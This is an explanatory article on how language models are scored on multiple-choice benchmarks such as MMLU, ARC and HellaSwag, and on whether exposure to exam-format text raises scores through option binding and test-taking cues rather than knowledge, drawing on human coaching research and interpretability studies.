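# Does exam-format text in training data inflate multiple-choice scores beyond contamination?

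## How language models take multiple-choice tests

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, by far the longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Many developers end pretraining with midtraining, a short stage on selected and often synthetic data, which can include textbooks, worked problems and questions with answers. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been tuned to follow instructions.

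Much of the evidence about what language models know comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) report that 71% of the tasks on the model card for OpenAI's GPT-4 are multiple-choice, as are 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. These tests are attractive because they are easy to mark, since a program only has to check which option the model chose. Free-form answers are harder to mark because two sentences can give the same answer in different words, and the best automatic tools for spotting this are themselves language models, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*.

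Three of these tests, or benchmarks, come up again and again:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects.
- ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) consists of grade-school science questions, with an Easy set and a Challenge set of questions that simple retrieval and word-association programs got wrong.
- HellaSwag asks for the best continuation of a short passage, where people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

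In all of them each question has one right answer, and the wrong options are distractors.

Multiple-choice questions appear on quiz sites and exam-preparation pages, and developers write more of them for training. Exam-format text means training text laid out as questions with listed options and a marked answer, whatever its origin. A model's format exposure is how much of this text it has trained on, whether or not the text includes the test's own questions. If format exposure raises scores by itself, two models with equal knowledge but different format exposure can get very different scores on the same test.

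### One question, two formulations

An evaluator can put a multiple-choice question to a model in two ways. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, illustrate them with an ARC question about the Earth's core. In the multiple-choice formulation the model sees the options with their letters (the wording is slightly changed):

```
Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
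 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

The evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. This requires only one pass through the model. The prompt usually begins with a few solved questions, five in the case of MMLU, to show the model what to do.

In the cloze formulation the options disappear from the prompt:

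```
Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
Answer: ____
```

The evaluator fills the blank with "basalt", then "iron", "magma" and "quartz", and each time computes how probable the model finds that answer after the question. For an answer *y* made of *m* tokens, following a prompt *x*, the score is

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

and the answer with the highest total wins. The model never has to produce a letter, and it never sees one option beside another.

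OpenAI's researchers introduced the cloze formulation for GPT-3 in 2020 because a lettered list is unnatural for a plain text predictor to complete and GPT-3 scored much higher without one. Evaluators have since moved back towards letters for stronger models, which learn to answer by letter partway through training.

Many APIs for commercial chat models do not reveal token probabilities, so evaluators show the model the lettered options, let it write its choice, and extract the letter from the reply. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, uses this method even though probabilities would be simpler, on the ground that first-token probabilities have proved brittle. This is still the multiple-choice formulation because the model sees the options.

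### Why cloze scores need correcting

A raw cloze score is the sum of the log probabilities of an answer's tokens. Each extra token makes the sum more negative, so shorter answers have an advantage unrelated to whether they are correct. Suppose a model gives the one-token answer "iron" a probability of 0.10 and gives each of the four tokens in "mostly iron and nickel" a probability of 0.40. The longer answer has a total probability of 0.40⁴, or about 0.026, so it scores lower than "iron" even though each of its tokens is four times as likely.

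The obvious remedy is to divide the log-probability by the length of the answer, which in this example reverses the result (−0.92 per token against −2.30). Length can be measured in tokens or characters, and the choice is disputed. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization*, a note from the group behind a widely used evaluation library, rejects tokens because two models that give identical probabilities to every string, but split the strings into tokens differently, would get different scores. Gu and colleagues reply that the correction only ranks the options within a single model, where the tokenizer stays the same. They add that dividing by characters favours "yes" over "no" merely for being one letter longer. Their reply is fair, but it does not resolve EleutherAI's concern about comparing models.

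Length is not the only distortion. Some answers are improbable because their wording is rare: "whirlpool bath" is a less likely phrase than "bathtub" after almost any question. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, describe the general problem as a confusion between how likely a text is as an answer and how likely it is as English. If the question is which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*, Shakespeare's line may lose simply because nobody writes like that. The usual correction divides the probability of the answer after the question by its prior probability, that is, its probability after a bare "Answer:". What remains is how much the question raised the answer's chances:

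score = log [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:") ]

These choices matter a good deal. Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models under each scheme, and the averages, in percent correct, came out as follows (OpenBookQA is another set of elementary science questions):

| Benchmark | No correction | Per token | Per character | Divided by prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 |
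| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| MMLU | 39.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 |

Every column shows the same models with the same knowledge, so the columns differ only in how the scores are calculated. On OpenBookQA, the choice of calculation alone changes the score by 21 points. No single correction works best on every benchmark, and Gu and colleagues chose one for each benchmark partly by looking at which gave the best scores. Cloze scoring doesn't require the model to choose an answer letter, but it doesn't measure knowledge directly either.

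The cloze formulation cannot properly score questions whose correct answer depends on the other options, whichever correction is applied. "None of the above" is right or wrong only in relation to the other options, which a cloze prompt leaves out, so its score can reflect only how often the phrase follows that kind of question. "All of the above" has the same problem, as do questions that ask for the best of several defensible answers.

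### Four ways to a higher score

A model's score can rise because the model knows more of the subject. This is what the test is for.

A multiple-choice score can also rise because the model has become better at option binding, the skill of linking an answer's content to its letter and responding with that letter. Robinson and colleagues, who call this symbol binding, illustrate its absence with a question they gave GPT-3. When the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, the model's most likely answer was "A", pizza. When they reversed the order, its most likely answer was still "A", which now meant French beans. A tendency to favour a letter or position regardless of content is called a letter prior.

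To measure option binding, Robinson and colleagues put each question's options in every possible order, 24 of them for four options, and took the share of orderings that led to the model's most frequent answer. A model that always says "A" gets 25%, because each option sits at "A" in a quarter of the orderings, while a model that picks the same option wherever it appears gets 100%, even if that option is wrong. On 100 OpenBookQA questions, the older GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 with further training on code, and the largest InstructGPT, its version with further training on following instructions, were roughly twice as consistent as GPT-3. They suspect that code helps because programs constantly refer to items by a label or an index, although a version of GPT-2 with extra training on code did no better than the original. Models therefore probably learn option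 binding from exam-format text, but perhaps not only from it.

Test-wiseness is a third route. The term comes from research on human examinees. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness* quotes the standard definition, written by Millman, Bishop and Ebel in 1965: "a subject's capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test" for a high score. For language models, it means skill at picking the right option from cues in the test, without knowing the subject. These cues come from question writers' habits. The right option is often the longest, because the writer took care to make it strictly true. It may repeat a word from the question, or be the only option that fits the question's grammar. It may also share the most elements with the other options, because the writer made the wrong options by altering parts of it.

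People do use such cues. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two 24-item tests built around six of them, on which 39 entering medical students averaged about 65%. A language model that is given each question separately cannot use one of the six, an answer that another question gives away. It can use the other five if it has seen enough exams to learn them. Badly written questions can mislead test-takers as well as help them. *BenchMarker* reports that ten commercial models were less accurate on questions that broke two or more rules of good question writing.

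Contamination means that the training data contains the test's own questions, verbatim or nearly so. A model that has seen a question with its answer may recall the answer. Balepur and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training data contained 45% of the test set of RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exams. *BenchMarker* found higher accuracy on contaminated questions than on clean ones, but questions that circulate widely online may also be easier, so the gap does not measure how much contamination itself raised accuracy. Developers search for contamination by matching text, which misses reworded test questions, known as semantic duplicates.

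Exam-format text can affect scores through all of these at once. A page of chemistry questions teaches some chemistry, shows how letters match options (option binding), reveals the habits of question writers (test-wiseness) and may contain an item from the test. Exam-format text inflates scores beyond contamination to the extent that the remaining gain, after contamination is excluded, comes from test-wiseness rather than knowledge or option binding. Option binding is hard to classify because it adds no subject knowledge, but without it the test cannot detect the knowledge a model has.

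### A small model of accuracy

Some arithmetic makes the difference plainer. Take a test with four options per question. Let K be the share of questions whose answers the model knows, b the share of those on which option binding succeeds, and g the hit rate on everything else. Then

accuracy = K·b + (1 − K·b)·g

Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers (K = 0.40). Early in training it cannot bind at all, so its letters are as good as random (b = 0, g = 0.25) and its accuracy is 0.25, regardless of what it knows. If training on exam-format text then makes binding perfect and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55. If the model also learns enough cues, such as option lengths, to choose correctly on 40% of the questions it does not know, g rises to 0.40 and accuracy to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.64.

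K has not changed. The rise from 0.25 to 0.55 reveals knowledge the model already had, and the rise from 0.55 to 0.64 is inflation. Someone who sees only the full rise from 0.25 to 0.64 cannot tell how much of it is inflation.

*NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) describes the usual "correction for guessing" in educational testing, which subtracts W/(C − 1) from the number of right answers, where W is the number of wrong answers and C the number of options. The formula assumes that an examinee either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options. With four options, a blind guesser gets on average one question right for every three wrong, so the formula subtracts one right answer for every three wrong ones. If the test-taker answers every question, as language models normally do, the corrected score for four options is (score −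 0.25)/0.75, where score is the fraction of questions answered correctly. The table applies this formula to the stages above and adds a model that knows more but has no test-wiseness.

| Model | K | b | g | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option binding | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Full binding, blind guessing | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Full binding, test-wise | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
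| Full binding, more knowledge | 0.52 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The correction recovers K in the two rows that meet its assumption of full binding and blind guessing (b = 1 and g = 0.25). It changes the test-wise model's score from 0.64 to 0.52, which is 12 points too high, and gives the model without option binding a zero, which is 40 points too low. The last two rows have the same score and corrected score, although one of the models knows considerably more. Contamination can also produce a score of 0.64. If a fifth of the questions that the model did not know had leaked and it remembered them all, they would count as known, so K would be 0.52 and a blind guesser would score 0.64.

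Frary called the name "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer for much the same reason. In one of his examples, an examinee doesn't know the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one distractor in each. On average, the examinee guesses 5 right and 10 wrong, which still earns 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points, under the formula. He also notes that when nobody leaves blanks, corrected scores are a linear transformation of the raw ones. The correction therefore lowers every score in a table of language models that all answer every question, without changing their ranking.

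The largest weakness of the accuracy model is that it treats knowledge as all or nothing. Wilcox, in *Bounds on the k out of n Reliability of a Test*, notes that studies of human examinees often contradict this "knowledge or random guessing" picture, and he works instead with examinees who eliminate as many distractors as they can and guess among the remaining options. Under that assumption, g can exceed 0.25 without any test-wiseness. Suppose a language model, using subject knowledge, can rule out two distractors on 60% of the questions it does not know and none on the other 40%. Then g = 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.40, the same figure as in the example. The step from 0.55 to 0.64 therefore counted as inflation only because the example stipulated that the gain came from cues.

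Hiding the question from the model doesn't settle where a high g comes from either. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that reasoning models shown only the options sometimes rely on shallow cues, but more often try to infer the missing question, which can take real knowledge. The hit rate can also fall below 0.25 when an examinee confidently believes a distractor. Wilcox allows for this kind of misinformation, which good distractors are designed to detect.

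The formula also assumes that binding is equally reliable on every question the model knows, that the model always gets a known question right when binding succeeds, and that its hit rate is g both when binding fails and when it does not know the answer. The last assumption is doubtful when g is high, because most test-wiseness cannot raise the score without binding. For example, a model that has learned that the longest option tends to be right still has to give that option's letter. Without binding, the model falls back on its letter prior, which gives a hit rate of 0.25 only if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, as they roughly are in the common benchmarks.

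K measures what the model can recognise when it sees the options, so a K of 0.40 does not mean that the model would answer 40% of the questions correctly without them. Frary gives the example of spelling, where people can pick out the correct spelling of a word that they could not have written down themselves.

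## The view that exam practice inflates scores

The worry that exam technique inflates scores is older than language models. Yang (2000), in *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English*, traces it to the psychologist Thorndike, who wrote in 1951 that being good at spotting stray cues helps people on many tests. Thorndike called the resulting differences in scores "systematic invalid variance", meaning that they follow a pattern but don't reflect what the test is supposed to measure.

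Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, raise the same worry about language models, which can exploit the structure of a multiple-choice test. The inflation view adds a claim about where models learn to do this. Its strongest version runs as follows:

1. Exam-format text contains regularities that have nothing to do with the subject.
2. A model that learns to predict the next token makes smaller errors if it picks them up.
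3. Benchmarks contain the same regularities.
4. So more exam-format text raises benchmark scores, even if the model learns no more of the subject and never sees the test's questions.

The conclusion follows only if the premises all hold for the same cue. The position of the right answer, for example, is very regular in amateur quizzes but nearly useless on most benchmarks.

### What question writers give away

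In a 1965 analysis that Yang reproduces, Millman, Bishop and Ebel divide test-wiseness into two groups of skills. Those in the first group work on any test and consist of using time well, avoiding careless errors, guessing when it is likely to help the score, and reasoning from the options. Those in the second depend on the test writer's habits and consist of answering as the writer intended and using the cues the writer leaves.

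Much of this means little for a language model. It doesn't need a schedule for getting through the paper, and a model that always gives a letter already follows the advice to guess. Reasoning from the options and using cues do carry over. Besides length, grammar and words repeated from the question, a model could learn these regularities from quiz pages:

- Writers tend to qualify the right option more carefully than the others.
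- Distractors often contain absolute words such as "always" and "never". One exception makes such a statement false, so adding "always" is an easy way to write a wrong option.
- Writers tend to put the right answer in the middle of the list, or in the middle of the range when the options are numbers.
- Some writers add "all of the above" mainly when it is true, which makes it a good bet. Even with a more careful writer, an examinee who knows that two options are true can choose it without checking the third.
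- If two options contradict each other, at most one can be right, and often one of them is. If two options imply each other, a question with a single right answer rules out both.
- Some distractors are absurd, and an examinee can eliminate them and guess among the rest.

Two further patterns can give away the right answer, which may be the option least like the others or the one most like them. *BenchMarker* illustrates the first, the "odd one out", with a question whose options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. Only the soda can contains a drink, so a guesser might pick it and be right. Smith described the second, convergence, in 1982. Yang gives one of Smith's examples, with the options "before breakfast", "on a full stomach", "with meals" and "before going to bed". The right answer, "before breakfast", is most like the rest because it shares a reference to food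 with two of them and a reference to time of day with the other. When Smith showed adults only the options, their choices converged on the right one.

An examinee who has never seen an exam could not know whether to look for the most typical option or the least typical one. Millman and colleagues' list of cues has entries such as "longer (shorter)" because question writers differ. A cue helps only an examinee who knows this kind of writer's tendencies, and examinees learn those by seeing many questions with their answers. This is the best reason to think that exposure to the exam format in particular would teach test-wiseness.

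### Where the right answer sits

Answer position is the best-measured regularity. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003), in *Guess Where*, found that people who write a single question favor middle positions for the right answer by up to 3 or 4 to 1, and that people who answer a single question look for it there by a similar ratio. The pattern almost disappears from the answer keys of real exams because test makers deliberately balance them. Examinees still lean somewhat toward the middle, and on a typical four-option test about 55% of the wrong answers they choose are in the two central positions.

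That is only slightly more than half, but if people guess with the same leaning, they pick the right answer 27.5% of the time when it is in a given middle position and 22.5% when it is at a given end. Attali and Bar-Hillel report that questions with middle answers are easier and less effective at separating strong examinees from weak ones.

Balancing the answer key creates its own pattern. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, examined the keys of ten published SATs, the American college admission test, and found the correct letters more evenly spread than chance would produce. No letter was correct more than three times in a row, although a random key of that size would contain about seven longer runs. In the five-option sections, consecutive answers shared a letter 16% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

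An examinee can exploit this with what Bar-Hillel and Attali call the underdog strategy. Whatever the subject of the test, the examinee answers every question they can, counts how often each letter has come up, and gives the rarest letter for all the rest. In simulations with 10,000 test-takers at each of nine levels of knowledge, the strategy raised the share of guesses that were correct from about 20% to between 22% and 33%. On the verbal section, which is scored from 200 to 800, the gain was 10 to 16 points.

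### What people gain from technique and coaching

Yang looked for cues in a professionally made practice version of the TOEFL, a test universities use to check applicants' English. Using two judges and a statistical analysis of answers from 390 Chinese candidates, Yang classified 48% to 64% of the listening and reading questions as open to test-wiseness. Candidates scored significantly higher on those questions than on the others. Some of that difference may result from the selection method, because the candidates' own answers helped identify those questions.

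Yang then asked 23 test-wise and 17 test-naive students to think aloud while they worked. The test-wise students used cues more often and more effectively, but they also knew more of the subject. This fits Rogers and Bateson's 1991 finding, which Yang cites, that technique helps mainly when combined with partial knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about a topic can't tell which options are absurd. This complicates the inflation view, because points that seem to come from technique may depend partly on the ability the test is meant to measure.

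SAT coaching provides the longest record of how much deliberate practice raises exam scores, but its effect is hard to isolate because students choose whether to take a course. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* draws on 4,730 American students who took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the test, and then the SAT or its rival, the ACT. Average SAT scores were about 60 points higher than PSAT scores over the two sections combined, so most of the raw gain a coaching company advertises comes from the passage of time. Coached students gained 33 points more than uncoached students with the same PSAT score. They were also wealthier and more motivated, and adjusting for those differences reduced the advantage to 21 points.

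Other estimates come from different designs. Powers and Rock surveyed more than 4,000 SAT takers for *Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (1998), and about 500 of them had attended coaching outside school. *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT* averages controlled studies, most of them from the 1950s and 1960s. The largest estimates are in *Systematic reviews of the effects of preparatory courses on university entrance examinations* (2011), which pools comparisons of coached and uncoached students.

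| Source | Basis | Verbal gain | Maths gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT* | Average of controlled studies | about 9 | about 13 |
| Powers and Rock | National survey with statistical controls | 6–12 | 13–18 |
| *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* | National sample with statistical controls | 6–8 | 14–15 |
| *Systematic reviews of the effects of preparatory courses on university entrance examinations* | Pooled comparisons | 23.5 | 32.7 |

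The scale has a standard deviation of about 100 points, so even the highest figure is only a third of a standard deviation. In a 1983 review, DerSimonian and Laird estimated the effect at 10 points in matched or randomised studies and judged it too small to matter in practice. Bar-Hillel and Attali estimate that one verbal question is worth five or six points near the middle of the range, so Powers and Rock's verbal estimate amounts to one or two extra correct answers.

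Test technique does not account for all of this gain. According to What Works Clearinghouse's *ACT/SAT Test Preparation and Coaching Programs* (2016), a US government review, courses familiarise students with the format and teach test-taking strategies, but they also drill skills such as factoring polynomials. A student who gets better at factoring has learned some algebra. The review rated the effects of coaching as positive, based on the 6 of 26 studies that met its standards.

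### How far the comparison with students goes

The comparison between students and models holds in one important respect, because both see questions from the same kinds of writers. If those writers have habits that give answers away to students, a model can learn the same habits from its training text. For both students and models, practice helps most when it resembles the test.

The size of the coaching effect is a poor guide to the size of the effect in models, though. The uncoached students in these studies had been taking multiple-choice tests for years, so the studies measure what a few more weeks of practice add. A model that has read no exam-format text is roughly like a student who has never seen a multiple-choice question, and no study has a control group of such students. A model that has read a great deal of exam-format text has seen far more questions than any student could. The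 difference between the two models could therefore be much larger than 20 or 30 SAT points. Part of it would be option binding (linking each answer to its letter), which a student learns from the test instructions.

Coached students also choose when to use a trick, turning to cues only for questions they can't otherwise answer. A model that answers in a single token doesn't separate the two, because what it has learned about the subject and what it has learned about option length both affect the same probability, so a cue can override subject knowledge. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that option length often outweighed the visual evidence when the options were hard to tell apart. Models that reason in writing before they answer are more like the students, since they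 can eliminate options one at a time.

Some human test-taking techniques don't transfer to models. The underdog strategy requires the whole answer sheet, and evaluators usually give a model each question separately. A model might still learn from balanced answer keys that letters seldom repeat, and use the letters of the solved examples in its prompt to guess the next answer. This wouldn't help if the evaluator chose the examples independently of the question.

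Self-selection, on the other hand, has a close counterpart in model training. Developers who add a lot of exam-format text to their training data probably take more care over the rest of the data too, so comparing their models with other people's resembles comparing students who chose coaching with those who didn't. Researchers can avoid this problem more easily with models than with students, by training the same model twice, with and without the exam-format text.

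### What next-token training would pick up

The claim that training favours these regularities has some simple mathematics behind it. A model's error on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Suppose that a model reads quiz pages on a subject it knows nothing about, and that the right letter is A, B, C or D with frequencies q₁ to q₄. If the model gives the letters probabilities p₁ to p₄, its average error on the answer is

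error = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + q₃ log p₃ + q₄ log p₄)

which is smallest when each p equals the corresponding q. The best thing that an ignorant model can do is to learn how often each letter is right.

*VietMed-MCQ* (2026) describes a synthetic set of 3,190 questions on Vietnamese traditional medicine that shows how much a model could gain from learning how often each letter is correct. Before any shuffling, the right answer was B for 50.3% of the questions, A for 22.4%, C for 20.1% and D for 7.2%. On this key, a model that treats the letters as equally likely has an average log loss of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). A model that has learned the frequencies but no medicine has a loss of 1.19, about a seventh lower. On a test with the same key, it could score 50.3% by always answering B.

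Knowledge lowers the error much further than cues do, and the error reaches zero if a model is certain of every answer and right. Training strengthens whatever reduces the error, so it can strengthen either one. Cues are probably easier to learn than knowledge for a small model, or on a subject that the rest of the training data barely covers.

There is some evidence that models absorb the habits of question writers. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote quiz questions, it put the right answer at B or C about 80% of the time. That 4-to-1 ratio is at the top of the range that Attali and Bar-Hillel give for people. The paper suggests that the training data may be the cause. Models showed a weaker bias when answering questions than GPT-4o did when writing them, so a bias in writing questions need not lead to an equally strong one in answering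 them.

The format of training questions can also directly shift a model's answers. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), models trained on two-option questions overused A and B on a ten-option test, while models trained on ten-option questions used the letters almost evenly. The models were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's correct answers, so the result supports the claim about next-token training only by analogy.

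Other findings suggest that quiz pages don't explain every bias. If preferences for particular answer letters came directly from the training data, models trained on the same data should share them, but *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found no consistent pattern across different sizes of Meta's Llama models. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) traces small models' preference for "A" to ordinary English, where many sentences begin with that word. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", which begins even more sentences, the small models preferred "I".

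The source of the preference for long options is also uncertain. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* calls the preference a learned statistical prior because it persists across models, datasets and model sizes. In one model it appeared in the middle layers, well before the output, so it is probably not an artifact of how the answer is read off. This doesn't show which training text produced it. It could come from exams, or from ordinary prose, where careful statements tend to be long. Only experiments that vary just the amount of exam-format text can separate the two.

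### Whether the benchmarks share the cues

The main objection to the inflation view is that a regularity in quiz pages helps only if the benchmark has it too. For letters this is easy to show. On questions that the model doesn't know, its hit rate from a letter habit is

g = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + p₄q₄

where p is now how often the model picks each letter and q is how often each letter is right on the benchmark. If the benchmark's key is even, every q is 0.25 and g is 0.25 whatever the model has learned. A model that answered B to everything after reading unbalanced quizzes would gain nothing on such a benchmark.

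Cues in the wording of the options work in the same way. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers, matches options to their letters perfectly and picks the longest option whenever it doesn't know. If the longest option is right on 40% of the unknown questions, the habit adds 9 points over blind guessing. It adds nothing if the longest option is right on 25% of them, and it lowers the score by 6 points if the benchmark's writers have padded the wrong options enough to reduce that figure to 15%. An evaluator can check for this habit by changing the options' lengths. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) does this by adding uninformative detail to either the right option or a wrong one.

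Defenders of the inflation view reply that many benchmarks came from the same kinds of exams as the quiz pages, which is true of some of the most important ones. Of the 12 benchmarks BenchMarker audits, MMLU, ARC and two sets of mathematics questions come from student exams. Paid online workers wrote five others, including OpenBookQA. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and the remaining two came from researchers or from experts working with a model.

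The reply is weaker than it looks, because the benchmarks that most resemble quiz pages also tend to be better written. BenchMarker finds more flaws in crowdsourced and machine-made questions than in exams by educators, who have rules against giveaways. Crowdsourced benchmarks may be full of cues, but not necessarily the ones found in a school chemistry quiz. Raman and colleagues cite a simple decision tree that gets almost 80% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, without seeing the questions. The researchers who created TruthfulQA wrote it themselves, so exam pages would not necessarily teach a model the patterns the tree uses.

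*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) finds that different language models write similar distractors, which mostly differ from those people write. A model trained on synthetic questions might therefore learn cues that help little on MMLU but work on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, for which a language model wrote many of the distractors. *ABCD* (2026) reports that many models do best on MMLU-Pro when the options are in their original order, and takes this as a sign that the models rely on position. A model that had memorised leaked questions would show the same pattern, so the result doesn't distinguish the effect of exam practice from that of contamination.

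Options-only tests show most directly whether a benchmark contains usable cues, although a model may also use real knowledge to work out the missing question. Even where the cues exist, they matter less as models improve. With perfect option binding, the number of points that cues add is

inflation = (1 − K)(g − 0.25)

where K is the share of answers the model knows. If cues raise g to 0.40, a model that knows 40% of the answers gains 9 points and a model that knows 90% gains 1.5. The inflation view is therefore most plausible for small models, for models early in training and for tests that are still hard. The extreme case is a test on an invented organ, where K is zero and knowledge of the subject can't explain a score above chance.

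## The view that the gain is real

Most tests cover real subjects that a model knows something about, so a score that rises with exposure to the exam format may simply reflect that knowledge more accurately. One argument for this view is that lettered options hide what a model knows until it learns option binding, the matching of each letter to its answer, so the earlier score was too low. A second is that exam pages teach the model, both by stating facts and by giving it practice in retrieving them.

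### When letters hide knowledge

Robinson and colleagues argued for hidden knowledge in 2022, when developers used the cloze formulation for nearly all multiple-choice tests of large language models. Their models are now outdated, but the experiment is still useful because each model answered the same questions in both formulations. The table gives the percentage correct, and its cloze columns use whichever correction did best. StoryCloze asks for the right ending to a four-sentence story, and RACE-m is the middle-school part of the RACE reading exams.

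| Model | OpenBookQA, cloze | OpenBookQA, letters | StoryCloze, cloze | StoryCloze, letters | RACE-m, cloze | RACE-m, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4 | 41.4 | 76.4 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| InstructGPT | 58.4 | 77.4 | 82.4 | 97.6 | 66.8 | 89.6 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 83.0 | 84.0 | 97.4 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

GPT-3, which was poor at option binding, did worse with letters than with cloze on all three tests. On OpenBookQA, InstructGPT scored 36 points higher than GPT-3 with letters but only one point higher with cloze. The cloze scores suggest that training on instructions taught the model almost no elementary science, although the letter scores alone would suggest that it taught a lot.

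The first 16 of those 36 points bring the letter score up to GPT-3's cloze score, as expected if the letters had been hiding knowledge. The other 20, which take it well beyond the cloze score, are harder to interpret. They may arise partly because cloze scores are sensitive to wording. When Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the capitalisation of the options, Codex lost about 12 points on average in the cloze formulation and about 1 with letters. A model that is given the options together can also compare them, which is a legitimate way to find the best answer. But it can equally compare their lengths or pick the odd one out, so some of the 20 points could be test-wiseness.

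Codex scored higher answering with letters than under cloze scoring on 16 of 20 datasets. The average advantage was 8.3 points with no solved examples in the prompt, 12.2 with one, and 9.7 with as many as would fit. The largest advantage, 44 points, was on Cosmos QA, a reading test. Part of that gap reflects a weakness of cloze scoring, because the test's options have irregular spacing.

Robinson and colleagues argue that contamination can't explain the advantage, since a model that had memorised the answers would assign them high probability in either formulation. This is a good argument against the model having memorised the text of the answers, but it doesn't rule out the model having memorised their letters. However, shuffling the options did not systematically lower Codex's scores, as it would have if Codex had memorised the letters.

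*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap in Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind models. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on MMLU by letter, which is close to chance, and 32% by the text of the answers. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. Only the larger model beat chance at picking the option that contained a given random token, a task that required no factual knowledge. The smaller model therefore had some knowledge that it couldn't express as a letter.

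That hidden knowledge was modest, though. The text score rose by 33 points between the two sizes and the letter score by 42, so most of the larger model's advantage in letter score probably reflects greater knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that option binding appeared only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, rather than because the skill is hard to learn. If they are right, more exam-format text would have produced the skill in smaller models too.

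### How a chosen option becomes a letter

The hidden-knowledge argument assumes that choosing an option and naming its letter are separate steps. Researchers have tested this by looking inside models. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer updates. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt determines the next token, so information about the right option has to reach that position and be converted into a letter.

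Researchers trace this information in two main ways. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the hidden state, such as which option the model will choose. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The other method, activation patching, tests whether the model uses it. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the other and check whether the answer changes.

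Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, patched three small open models. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, and also patched them. Together with the work on Chinchilla, these studies suggest the following sequence for the question about the Earth's core, where "iron" is option B:

1. As the model reads the options, the hidden state at the end of each line comes to contain information about whether that option is right.
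2. By the end of the list, before the model reaches "Answer:", a probe can read which position has won, in this case the second. Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters while leaving the options in place, and the probe still found the winning position at this point, but not its new letter.
3. Attention heads that Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers carry information from the text of the winning option, "iron", to the last token of the prompt.
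4. Other heads, called correct letter heads, use this information to find the matching label and make "B" more probable.
5. Later layers raise the probability of "B" further.

Only a small part of the network does the last steps. In the larger Chinchilla, 32 of 5,120 attention heads and 13 other components accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, using questions that it answered correctly whether the right option was at A or B. When they copied the last token's hidden state from one version of a question into the other, the model's letter changed decisively at layer 24, and a single attention head was responsible. The key layers were largely the same for HellaSwag as for a simple question about colours, so the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on the subject.

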